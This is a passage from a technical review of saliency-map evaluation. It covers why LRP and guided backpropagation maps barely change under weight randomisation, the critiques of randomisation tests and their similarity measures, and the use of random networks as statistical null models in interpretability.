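| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.5725, 0.4275) | (0.5700, 0.4300) | 0.0024 |

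The difference between the two starting vectors is (1, −1), and A turns this into (0.3, −0.3). Each layer therefore multiplies the difference by 0.3, which leaves 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024 of it after five layers. Both vectors approach (4/7, 3/7), which depends on A and not on the class.

In general, the product approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector c. Applying such a matrix to any starting vector gives a multiple of c, so the output layer can change only the map's scale or sign. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it. Geometrically, the columns of the first matrix span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix gives mixtures of those columns, which lie inside the cone, so the cone narrows with each layer.

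Sixt and colleagues prove a theorem about an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices of bounded size that approaches a limit. The product of the matrices tends to rank one if no column of the limit is all zeros and no two of its columns are orthogonal. Non-negative columns are orthogonal only if they have no non-zero entry in the same row, which happens when two units draw on entirely separate units below. The identity matrix has such columns, and a product of identity matrices is still the identity matrix.

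Fully connected layers meet these conditions. Convolutional layers converge more slowly, because each filter covers a small area and relevance from distant parts of the image takes more layers to mix. A real network has finitely many layers, so the theorem doesn't by itself show that the maps will be identical. But when Sixt and colleagues multiplied random non-negative matrices with sizes taken from VGG-16, seven were enough to leave a single direction, up to rounding error.

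*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) reported the predicted result for deep Taylor decomposition, which uses the same positive-only rule. The maps for two classes were almost identical when their logits had the same sign. When the signs differed, the map for the class with the negative logit was zero everywhere, so the distance between the maps was large. Averaging this distance over many pairs of classes would make the method look somewhat class-sensitive, even though only the sign of the logit affected the map.

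### How gradients and DeepLIFT escape

The ordinary gradient is also a product of matrices, but these contain the network's weights, which can be positive or negative. Changing one sign in the example, from 0.3 to −0.3 in A, is enough to keep the vectors for the two classes from converging. After five layers they are about (−0.14, −0.12) and (0.16, −0.18), which are almost at right angles. The basic LRP rule also keeps the classes distinct for this reason, because it equals gradient × input on many ReLU networks.

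DeepLIFT passes back the differences between the input's activations and those of a reference input. It keeps separate scores for positive and negative changes, but relevance can cross from one to the other through negative weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed this crossing, DeepLIFT's maps converged too, which is good evidence that convergence depends on the signs.

A method can have some negative entries and still converge, as LRP α2β1 did. With α5β4, which gives negative entries more weight, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and the maps were noisier.

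*Hidden Monotonicity* tests the argument from the opposite direction. Zimmermann and Loho split a trained ReLU network into two networks with only non-negative weights. The difference between their outputs is exactly the original output. Their method, SplitLRP, applies the ε-rule, which is close to the basic rule and keeps class information on an ordinary network. On the split network, every backward matrix is non-negative. SplitLRP is the LRP variant for which only SSIM, at about 0.5, had detected the randomisation of VGG-16's last three layers, while the rank correlation stayed between 0.999 and 1.000. Zimmermann and Loho attribute this insensitivity to the non-negative weights.

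A change of scale alone could explain the lower SSIM. Multiplying every score by 2.4 leaves the rank correlation at 1 but lowers SSIM to about 0.5, unless the maps are rescaled before the comparison. If that is what happened, the random layers changed little except the map's brightness, as the rank-one argument predicts. SplitCAM and SplitGrad, two other methods used on the same split network, subtract an offset during the backward pass to keep the values from growing too large. Their rank correlations were between 0.10 and 0.73.

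### Guided backpropagation partly redraws the image

Guided backpropagation discards negative signals at each ReLU but still multiplies by weights of both signs, so the rank-one theorem doesn't cover it. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) gives a different reason for its failure. The paper proves that in a random network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer, the guided backpropagation map for every class is approximately the input image if there are enough filters.

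To see why, take an image patch (1, 0) and eight filters pointing in evenly spaced directions. The patch activates three of them: (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Suppose the cat logit weights these three by 1, −1 and 1, and the dog logit weights them by 1, 1 and −1.

| | Cat | Dog | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1.41) | (1, 1.41) | 109° |
| Guided backpropagation | (1.71, −0.71) | (1.71, 0.71) | 45° |

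Guided backpropagation drops the filter with the negative weight and adds up the others. Every active filter points partly towards the patch, so a sum with only positive weights does too. With many random filters, the components perpendicular to the patch cancel, and the maps for both classes reproduce the patch. The true gradient includes both positive and negative weights, so the components along the patch also cancel, which leaves noise.

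This effect requires small filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough to recover 3 × 3 colour patches closely. A fully connected network, in which each unit takes the whole image as input, gave a worse picture with 70,000 hidden units than a convolutional network did with 64 filters.

In a trained network, guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image, because the filters do not respond to some patches, such as those without edges. In VGG-16, units in the first fully connected layer have very similar distributions of weights, so Nie and colleagues argue that guided backpropagation produces almost the same picture from each unit. The map for any class is then a sum of these near-copies with positive weights. This step is an approximation based on histograms of the weights, not a theorem about trained networks, but the experiments support it. When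 Nie and colleagues randomised only the fully connected layers, the map hardly changed. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, the distance between maps for two random classes was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation.

They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. The guided backpropagation map therefore can't explain why the model classified the two photographs differently.

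### A single explanation for both failures

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proposes a single account of guided backpropagation, RectGrad, LRP α1β0 and deep Taylor decomposition. All four methods leave out terms in the backward pass in a way that makes the backward signal match the layer's activations more closely. Zheng and colleagues call this a negative filtering rule.

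They prove that, in a random network with one hidden layer and enough units, any such rule gives approximately the input. Nie and colleagues had assumed normally distributed weights, while this proof needs only independent weight vectors with no preferred direction. They also prove that if the signal arriving at a hidden layer is proportional to the layer's activations, the resulting map matches the input at least as well as a map made from a random signal. This second theorem requires the units' weight vectors to be orthogonal and equally long. Random VGG-16 weights nearly meet this condition, but trained weights meet it less well, and the trained network's maps matched the input less closely.

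Zheng and colleagues tested their account against the rank-one argument by deleting weights from the top layers instead of randomising them. In a fully connected layer, they kept the connections from only 0.25 per cent of the inputs. The maps lost much of their content, whereas randomising the weights had little effect. They conclude that these methods can respond to changes in the top layers, which they think would not happen if the rank-one argument were right.

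That seems too strong, because Sixt and colleagues expect complete insensitivity only once the product has fully converged, and they say convolutional layers converge slowly. Deleting so many connections also makes zero or orthogonal columns more likely, and their theorem excludes both. They also didn't apply the theorem to guided backpropagation. Both accounts could be right, with alignment explaining why the maps resemble the image and rank-one convergence explaining why positive-only rules become insensitive to the class.

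Zheng and colleagues suggest reading these maps as showing which input information the model uses, rather than as scoring each pixel's importance. On that reading, similar maps for "cat" and "dog" are unsurprising, but neither map explains why the model predicted one class rather than the other.

### What LRP's defenders recommend

LRP's developers treat the choice of rule as part of the method. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet, while α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. The α1β0 rule later produced the near-identical cat and dog maps. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) attributes LRP's good explanations partly to appropriate, theoretically motivated rules.

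More recent advice is to use different rules in different layers. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) use the basic rule in VGG-16's fully connected layers and the γ-rule in its convolutional layers. The γ-rule replaces each weight w with w + γ · max(w, 0). Setting γ to 0 gives the basic rule, and a very large γ gives α1β0. They let γ fall from 1 to 0.01 across the convolutional layers, so some negative contributions remain throughout. They also report that LRP does well when parts of the image are occluded.

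Sixt and colleagues had tested a similar mixture, with the basic rule in the fully connected layers and α1β0 or α2β1 in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, the maps responded to the fully connected layers, but mostly by making whole regions brighter or dimmer, while the fine detail within each region stayed the same. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the mixture did not prevent convergence across the whole image. These tests did not include the γ-rule, and the theorem doesn't apply directly to that rule because it has negative entries. To tell whether an LRP map can distinguish between classes, a reader therefore needs to know which rules and network produced it.

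### Subtracting one class from another

Another remedy is to build the comparison between classes into the map. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) found that LRP maps did not discriminate between classes, and proposed Contrastive LRP. This method computes one map for the chosen class and another for all the other classes together, scales each to the same total, subtracts the second from the first and keeps the positive part. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) compared the two methods on images that contained a zebra and other objects. Plain LRP highlighted the zebra, the other objects and parts of the background, while the contrastive version picked out the zebra.

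Sixt and colleagues object that the two maps being subtracted have still converged. In the two-unit example, subtracting "dog" from "cat" after five layers gives (0.0024, −0.0024), and the positive part is (0.0024, 0). Rescaled to full brightness, this looks perfectly specific to the cat. The difference does carry information about the class, but it is tiny, and the heat map doesn't show that it has been magnified about 400 times. In a deeper network, rounding errors could make up much of the difference.

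A saliency method can also explain the difference between two logits directly. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) did this for a photograph of a dog and a cat, for which a vision transformer gave "basenji" a logit of 8.14 and "Siamese cat" 7.59. The method learns a score for each of the image's 196 patches. Keeping only the top-scoring 2 per cent, about four patches, and filling the rest from an image that favoured neither class was enough to make "basenji" the top answer. The method optimises its scores for this kind of test, so the result shows that those patches are sufficient for this image, but not that the other patches had no effect on the model's output.

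## What passing or failing a randomisation test proves

A randomisation test alone cannot prove whether a saliency method explains a model. A method fails if its maps stay the same after random numbers replace the model's weights, and passes if they change. Researchers often conclude from a failure that the method does not explain the model. A failure is better evidence for that conclusion than a pass is for the opposite one.

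An edge detector ignores the model completely. If randomising the model's weights changes a method's map for even one image, the method does depend on the model. Unchanged maps can't prove that a method ignores the model, however many there are, because it might respond to the weights on some other image. In practice, researchers count a method as failing when its maps stay very similar on the images they tried, but that similarity can come from how they measured it, from the images or from the network.

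### Discarded signs and black pixels

The workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues reported rank correlations close to 1 between Integrated Gradients maps from trained and randomised networks on MNIST. *A Note about*, by Sundararajan and Taly, attributes these high correlations to the workshop paper's use of the absolute value of every score and its inclusion of pixels that score zero under any network.

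With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. Two maps of the same digit therefore tie on about four-fifths of their pixels, all at the bottom of the ranking, whatever the two networks compute. If a fraction p of the pixels score zero in both maps and the other absolute scores are unrelated, the expected rank correlation is about

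3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

This is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero, consistent with the value above 0.8 that Sundararajan and Taly found by simulation. When 80 per cent are zero, it is 0.98.

With the black pixels left out, the average correlation over 50 images dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomised, then levelled off near 0.4. The pixel values explain this remaining correlation too, because multiplying a digit image by each of two unrelated random vectors gives maps whose absolute scores have an average correlation of 0.424. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero.

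An average correlation of zero does not show that each map's correlation was near zero. If a random output layer reversed every sign in half of the maps and left the other half unchanged, the correlations of −1 and 1 would also average to zero. The maps that Sundararajan and Taly published are evidence against this explanation, because different parts of a digit 8 changed sign separately and continuous strokes broke into fragments.

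So Integrated Gradients does depend on the weights, and the workshop result comes mostly from taking absolute values on images with black backgrounds. This doesn't much help someone reading a heat map of absolute values, because the maps from the two networks still look alike. Sundararajan and Taly say they have not shown that the method is trustworthy, only that the workshop paper had not shown it to be untrustworthy.

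### Images and text

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani et al., 2021) tested how much of the surviving pattern comes from the multiplication by comparing Integrated Gradients with and without the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). On an Inception network, the maps without the factor looked random from the third stage of randomisation onwards, while the maps with it still showed the object. The SSIM between the original and randomised maps was almost twice as high with the factor as without it, because the factor puts the photograph's structure into both maps whatever the model's weights.

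They then ran the test on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so the researchers summed the scores over each list to get one score per word. Randomising the top layer was enough to change the scores, with or without the factor, and their median cosine similarity to the original scores was close to zero. The researchers suggest that embeddings have no outline to preserve, and that positive and negative scores cancel when summed.

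Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomisation for text than for images, but they used SSIM for the images and cosine similarity for the text. When they applied signed rank correlation to both, the median was close to zero in both cases, and for images it reached that level as soon as the last layer was randomised. The choice of measure may therefore explain some of the difference between text and images. Their advice to compare the map with and without the input multiplier, to see how much of it is just the picture, is still sound.

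### When both networks should highlight the same object

An MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct saliency map for a trained network would highlight the digit, and one for a random network might too, because its filters respond to strokes. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that when this happens, similar maps for the two networks are not evidence against the method. They suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where many photographs show a single centred object.

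They express the problem as a causal graph. The task T determines which images X there are to explain and what the trained model M has learned. The map S depends on the image and the model. This leaves an indirect path from model to map, M ← T → X → S, which runs through the task and the images. To remove its influence, they define the effect of the weights on the map for image x as an average over tasks:

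Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(T = t | X = x)

Here Mₜ is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random one. The original test is the special case in which T includes only ordinary tasks.

Yona and Greenfeld call the problem confounding. That may be the wrong word, because Adebayo and colleagues set the weights themselves and blocked the indirect path by keeping the image fixed. The formula is still useful for showing that the effect of the weights can differ between tasks, so finding no effect on one task doesn't mean there is none on others.

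Yona and Greenfeld built three tasks for which the correct map is known and should differ from a random network's:

- They deleted the bottom half of half the MNIST images and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST image. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99 per cent accuracy.
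- They paired small ImageNet photographs, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and one from a second group that included baboon, in random positions. The label was the class of the photograph from the first group. A ResNet18 reached an accuracy of about 77 per cent.

On the cut digits, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, even when the image was an ordinary whole digit. On the other two tasks, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the object that determined the label. For a picture of an espresso next to a baboon, the maps highlighted the espresso when the network had been trained on such pairs. They highlighted both halves when the network was random or had been trained only on ImageNet.

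Guided backpropagation therefore passes this version of the test. The evidence is example maps without similarity scores, but it refutes the claim that the method's maps never depend on the model. It is consistent with the finding that guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for every class. The method partly redraws whatever the network's filters respond to, and training on the pairs may have made the later filters unresponsive to baboons. In that case, the map would correctly show that the network ignores the baboon, but it wouldn't explain why the network predicted "espresso" rather than "banana".

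The original failure still matters for a single map. If a trained network and a random one give the same map for a photograph, that map is not evidence of what the trained network has learned, even if the method gives informative maps for other photographs.

### What survives when only the upper layers are random

The cascading test randomises layers from the output down, so the lower layers keep their learned weights until the last steps. Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map should therefore stay partly the same during those earlier steps. They write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the untouched lower part and g is the randomised upper part. If φ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output respond to it, so a faithful map must give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation.

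This can greatly affect the similarity score. The formula for black MNIST pixels also applies here. If φ ignores 80 per cent of the pixels, the absolute scores of a perfectly faithful map will have a rank correlation of about 0.98, even if the remaining scores are unrelated.

Binder and colleagues illustrate the argument with VGG-16. They kept everything up to layer 12, randomised the rest with five different sets of weights, and computed LRP maps. The outline of a fish, a golf ball and a flagstick stayed prominent, while a lake's surface and the grass stayed dark. They then computed a map for the sum of the activations at layer 12, which involves no upper layers. The lake and the grass were already dark in that map, so the pattern came from the lower part of the network.

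ResNets preserve even more, because their skip connections carry a layer's input past its weights and add it to the layer's output. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the new logits for the 1,000 ImageNet classes were still clearly correlated with the old ones. They used LRP to separate the relevance that passed through the skip connection from the relevance that passed through the random weights. The skip-connection part stayed practically the same and dominated the map. If the network still computes much the same answer, a map that changed completely would be wrong.

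They also prove that large activations tend to remain influential under random weights. Suppose every activation in one group is at least K times as large as every activation in another, and a unit multiplies them all by weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group's total exceeds it is at most

½ − (1/π) arctan(K √(n_large / n_small))

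where n is the number of activations in each group. With K = 10 and groups of equal size, this is about 3 per cent. With nine times as many small activations, it is about 9 per cent. The theorem covers a single unit, but it offers a reason why the brightest regions at layer 12 stay bright in the final map.

The workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues had conjectured a similar mechanism, in which features from the lower layers dominate the maps. They saw this as a weakness, while Binder and colleagues see it as a reason to expect a good map to change less under randomisation.

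This defence applies only while the lower layers keep their learned weights, so it doesn't cover a map that stays the same after every layer has been randomised, as the guided backpropagation map of the bone-age X-ray did. Adebayo and colleagues allow that such a map might still contain some information about the network's architecture, since even random convolutional networks are useful for tasks such as removing noise from images. They would use such a map only where information about the architecture is enough.

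### Random noise gets a nearly perfect score

A method that ignored the model and returned a new image of random noise each time would pass the test easily, because its maps would have an SSIM near zero. One factor of the SSIM formula is (2s + d) / (v₁ + v₂ + d), where s is the covariance of the two windows and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. The other factor compares the means and is never larger than 1 in absolute value. Two independent noise images have an expected covariance of zero, which reduces the first factor to d / (v₁ + v₂ + d). For maps scaled from −1 to 1, a usual value of d is 0.0036. If both variances are 0.1, SSIM is then at most 0.018, compared with 1 for two identical maps.

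Binder and colleagues prove that, among pairs of maps with the same means and variances and non-negative covariance, those with zero covariance have the lowest expected SSIM in absolute value. They prove similar results for rank correlation and mean squared error, so switching to one of these measures doesn't help. Adebayo and colleagues' calibration figures show the same pattern, with pairs of normally distributed noise images averaging an SSIM of 0.00023 and an absolute rank correlation of 0.00043.

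Running the method twice on the same model would show that it outputs random noise, because the two images would differ. But a method that used the model's weights to seed a random number generator would give the same map every time for the same model, and an unrelated map after any change to the weights. It would pass both the parameter and the label randomisation tests, even though its maps would mean nothing. Sarpong and Commey's warning that passing is not sufficient therefore holds even for a method that depends on every weight in the network.

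Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave statistically much like noise, though they are not random. Binder and colleagues think this resemblance is why gradient maps do so well in the test. Noise in a map and a real response to the weights both lower the similarity score, so you can't tell from the score alone which one lowered it.

### Guided backpropagation does better under occlusion

Binder and colleagues found that the methods that do well under randomisation do worse when researchers cover the highlighted parts of the image, which suggests that low similarity does not mean a better explanation. They tested three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) on 1,000 ImageNet images. For each map, they took the 30 square regions with the highest average score, replaced them one after another with the same regions from a blurred copy of the image, and recorded how far the predicted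 class's probability fell.

Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP lowered the probability substantially more than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients did. But guided backpropagation did worse than those three methods in the randomisation test.

The result shows that the two tests measure different things, but it doesn't establish that guided backpropagation explains the model better. Blurring mainly destroys edges and texture, and guided backpropagation tends to highlight edges. The comparison did not include an edge detector, which might have done well for the same reason. Choosing regions by their average score also favours smooth maps, because positive and negative scores in a noisy map cancel out within a region. Five of the six researchers, including Binder, were also among the inventors of LRP.

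Binder and colleagues acknowledge the usual weaknesses of removal tests but prefer occlusion because it at least tests explanations of the trained model. Nobody would deploy a network with random upper layers, and they find it unclear what practical property of a trained model the randomisation test is supposed to measure.

### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two new versions of the parameter test. The smooth version reduces noise before comparing the maps. It averages each network's maps E over N noisy copies of the image, and then measures the similarity of the two averages:

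similarity[ (1/N) Σ E(x + noiseᵢ; trained), (1/N) Σ E(x + noiseᵢ; randomised) ]

About 50 copies were enough for stable results. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, averaging considerably raised the similarity scores of gradient methods, which made them look worse, but it barely affected guided backpropagation. The largest difference in SSIM between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

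Hedström and colleagues see this as support for the noise argument, but the support is modest because about nine-tenths of the difference remained after averaging. Either most of the noise survives the averaging, or noise is not the main reason the methods score differently. Averaging gradients over noisy copies is also what SmoothGrad does, so the smooth test no longer evaluates the map that a user of the plain gradient would see. The researchers acknowledge that noise may be a real property of a method, and that removing it first could bias the result.

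Their efficient version drops the comparison between the two maps altogether. It sorts a map's scores into bins, with a share p_b of the pixels in bin b, and computes the entropy of this histogram:

ξ = −Σ p_b log p_b

Entropy is low when most pixels have similar scores and high when the scores are spread evenly over many bins. The test result is the relative rise in entropy after full randomisation:

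(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

The reasoning is that a random network's output is less informative, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered. The test needs only two maps per image. It also deals with the noise problem, since random noise has about the same entropy before and after randomisation, so it should score close to zero.

However, a histogram records how many pixels have each score, not where they are. Suppose randomisation moved all the bright pixels from a cat to a dog. The explanation would have changed completely, but the efficient test would give it zero, the same score as an unchanged map.

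In experiments with ten methods, random attribution did worse under the efficient test than under the original one, as it should. But in some settings it still ranked slightly above LRP's ε-rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the order from 2018. No method was best on every dataset and network.

Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests themselves on a scale from 0 to 1. A good test should give stable results after a slight disturbance to the input or the weights, and different results after a severe one. Across 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of methods, the efficient test had the highest rating in nine, the smooth test in seven and the original in none. Many of the differences were small. For one set of methods on VGG-16, the three ratings were 0.651, 0.649 and 0.650. No rating was higher than 0.74. A test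 can also be rated highly for consistency while measuring the wrong thing.

### The measure can decide which method wins

After full randomisation, the built-in maps in *qZACH-ViT* still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the originals, but their rank correlation was −0.163. A reader who saw only the cosine similarity would reject the maps as insensitive to the model's weights, but one who saw only the rank correlation would accept them.

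The study applied the same measures to five post-hoc methods on 28 medical images. Attention Rollout combines the transformer's attention weights across layers, and a second version adds gradients. The last column gives the overlap between the top-scoring 10% of patches in each map. Two unrelated maps would score about 0.10.

| Map | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
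| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

The method that changed most depends on the measure. Integrated Gradients changed most by cosine similarity, Grad-CAM had the rank correlation closest to zero, and RISE had the lowest overlap. *qZACH-ViT* concludes that Integrated Gradients is the most clearly sensitive by every measure, but Integrated Gradients had the second-highest overlap of the six methods. With only 28 images, the smaller differences may be due to chance. The highest cosine similarities probably occur because the maps have nearly equal positive scores, not because the maps didn't change.

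Even a low score can be hard to interpret. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) tested a method that learns a mask of the pixels sufficient for a prediction. After full randomisation of the model, the old and new masks for 100 ImageNet images had a correlation of 0.278 and a cosine similarity of 0.357. Their shared area was 4.2 per cent of the area that either mask covered. This last figure means little without the size of the masks, because two unrelated masks that each covered 8 per cent of the image would also score about 4.2 per cent.

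Researchers must also decide how much change counts as a pass. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) counts a method as sensitive to a layer if randomising that layer brings SSIM below 0.99. This threshold comes from earlier work on when people perceive two images as alike. A map with an SSIM of 0.95 would pass, although most people would probably call it unchanged by the standards of the 2018 experiments.

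Some later studies are more cautious about similarity measures. *Playing the Network Backward* left out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, and reported rank correlation and HOG similarity instead. This doesn't solve the noise problem, because the result about noise also holds for rank correlation.

### What the test can decide

The critics accept the basic idea behind the tests. Binder and colleagues agree that changing a model's weights should change its explanations, and Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug a model with a method that is independent of it. Adebayo and colleagues presented the tests as a way to rule out methods for particular tasks, "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Both sides can therefore accept a yes-or-no test that rejects methods whose maps do not depend on the model.

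Binder and colleagues object to using the similarity scores to rank the methods that pass. Ranking would require knowing how much a faithful map should change, which nobody knows. Part of the map should stay the same if the lower layers or skip connections remain intact, so the ideal similarity is not zero. A method can score closer to zero because it is more faithful or because it is noisier.

The yes-or-no test may reject few methods, though. Hedström and colleagues found that the maps from all ten methods they tested, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree under randomisation, so all ten pass. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that dependence on the model is "too weak a necessary condition" to separate the methods people use. They suggest comparing methods on artificial tasks with known answers instead.

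The test is more useful when it identifies which change has little effect on a map. Guided backpropagation maps depend on the filters in the lower layers, but they hardly change when VGG-16's fully connected layers are randomised. Those layers use the image's features to choose between classes. So the method may show which parts of an image the filters respond to, but it can't explain why the model chose one class over another.

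A user can apply the same reasoning to one photograph by randomising only the layers relevant to the question, then comparing the maps before and after with their signs kept and without the pixels that score zero by construction. If the map barely changes even though the logit does, it is not evidence about what those layers learned. If the map does change, the user still has to check whether the highlighted pixels affect the prediction, because a map of random noise seeded with the weights would change too.

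## Random networks as a null hypothesis

Any cutoff for passing a randomisation test is arbitrary, because nobody knows how much a faithful map should change. A hypothesis test instead compares the trained model with many null models, which lack the learned mechanism. It measures the same property of each model's explanation and checks whether the trained model's value stands out.

### Turning the check into a test

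*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Choose a statistic, a single number that captures what the explanation is supposed to show.
2. Compute it for the trained model.
3. Build B null models, explain each one by the same method, and compute the statistic for each.
4. Report p = (1 + number of null values at least as large as the trained model's) / (B + 1).

The added 1s count the trained model itself. If that model were another draw from the null models, its value would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 values, so a threshold of 0.05 would give a false alarm at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever B is.

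Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a dog, and a user wants to know whether the saliency map concentrates on the dog's head more than a random network's map would. With mᵢ for the score of pixel i, a suitable statistic is the share of saliency inside the head region R:

T = Σ|mᵢ| over the pixels in R / Σ|mᵢ| over all pixels

Suppose the share is 0.62, and 19 random networks give shares between 0.31 and 0.55. None reaches 0.62, so p = 1/20 = 0.05, the lowest value possible with 19 networks. If one had reached 0.62, p would be 0.10. With 99 random networks, p is 0.01 if none reaches 0.62 and 0.03 if two do. Adding networks makes p more precise but doesn't push it towards zero. If 3 per cent of all random networks reach 0.62, p will settle near 0.03.

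The random networks' shares are a fairer standard for judging the 0.62 than a uniform map's share, which would be 0.20 if the head covers 20 per cent of the image. Random convolutional networks mark edges too, and a dog's head has plenty of them, so comparing 0.62 with 0.20 can make it look too high.

The user has to choose the region before looking at the map. Choosing the head because it was the brightest part would bias the test, since every random network's map also has a brightest part, usually somewhere else. Testing many regions creates a similar problem. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0025 for 20 regions, and reaching it requires at least 399 null models.

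A map of random noise seeded with the network's weights would also rarely produce a small p-value in this form of the test, because it would put about 20 per cent of its saliency on the head for trained and random networks alike.

### What each null model rules out

| Null model | What it keeps | What a small p is evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The architecture and the image | The architecture and the image are enough to produce the result |
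| Training on shuffled labels | Also the training images and the fitting of labels to them | Fitting any labels to these images would produce the result |
| One block of layers reinitialised | All the other learned weights | The rest of the network produces the result without what that block learned |

For a gradient map, 99 networks with random weights need only 99 backward passes, while 99 networks with shuffled labels need 99 training runs. Reinitialising one block takes little compute, but a large p-value is hard to interpret if skip connections carry the signal around the block.

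A random network may highlight the same object as the trained one for unrelated reasons, so a large p doesn't show that a map is wrong. A small p doesn't show that the highlighted region matters to the prediction either. Suppose an input has ten coordinates, the signal can occur only in the first five, and the model adds those five up. Its gradient is 1 for each of those five and 0 for the rest. If the signal is in the third coordinate, the other four possible positions are empty but together receive 80 per cent of the saliency. Linear models with random weights would give those four about 40 per cent on average and would almost never reach 80. The test would therefore return a very small p for a region that contains no evidence. That result would correctly indicate that training shaped the map, but the map would still have feature leakage.

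### The dead salmon and the random language model

The paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The analysis divided the scan into small cubes, called voxels, and tested each for activity related to the task. Craig Bennett, the study's lead author, recalls in Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009) that some false positives were to be expected among 65,000 voxels, but he was astonished to find three of them clustered along the midline of the salmon's brain. The analysis had not corrected for the number of tests, and at a threshold of one in a thousand, 65,000 independent tests would produce about 65 false positives.

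*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on the language model BERT with all its weights randomized. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive or negative. Several correlations were significant at the 0.05 level without correction for multiple comparisons. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict whether the review was positive or negative from the activations, also did better than guessing.

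The researchers acknowledge that a correction for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations. The probe is a harder case, because activations in a random network can contain real information about the label. They therefore compared probes on the trained BERT with probes on 100 random versions, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than probes on the random versions.

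They repeated the comparison for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, and only the middle layers did better than the random networks. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already in the vectors that represent the words, and it is still there after those vectors pass through random layers. A third test used probes on the language model Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so in this case the test detected something that training had added.

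The study concludes that testing against fully random weights rules out all "dead salmons", or spurious findings. That is too strong, because each test still has up to a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, and testing every layer brings back the multiple-comparisons problem that the original dead salmon experiment demonstrated. With 100 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, which is above the 0.0042 threshold for a Bonferroni correction across BERT's 12 layers.

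### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an explanation can go wrong:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the random seed, the sample or the settings, or is a chance finding among many tests.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model badly, as one score per pixel does when the model multiplies two pixels together.
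- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measure and claim:** for example, a probe can read a label from the activations, and someone reports this as evidence that the network computes the label.

Standard statistical methods deal with estimation error, and null models with much of the mismatch. The paper argues that non-identifiability is the deeper problem because better uncertainty estimates can't resolve it.

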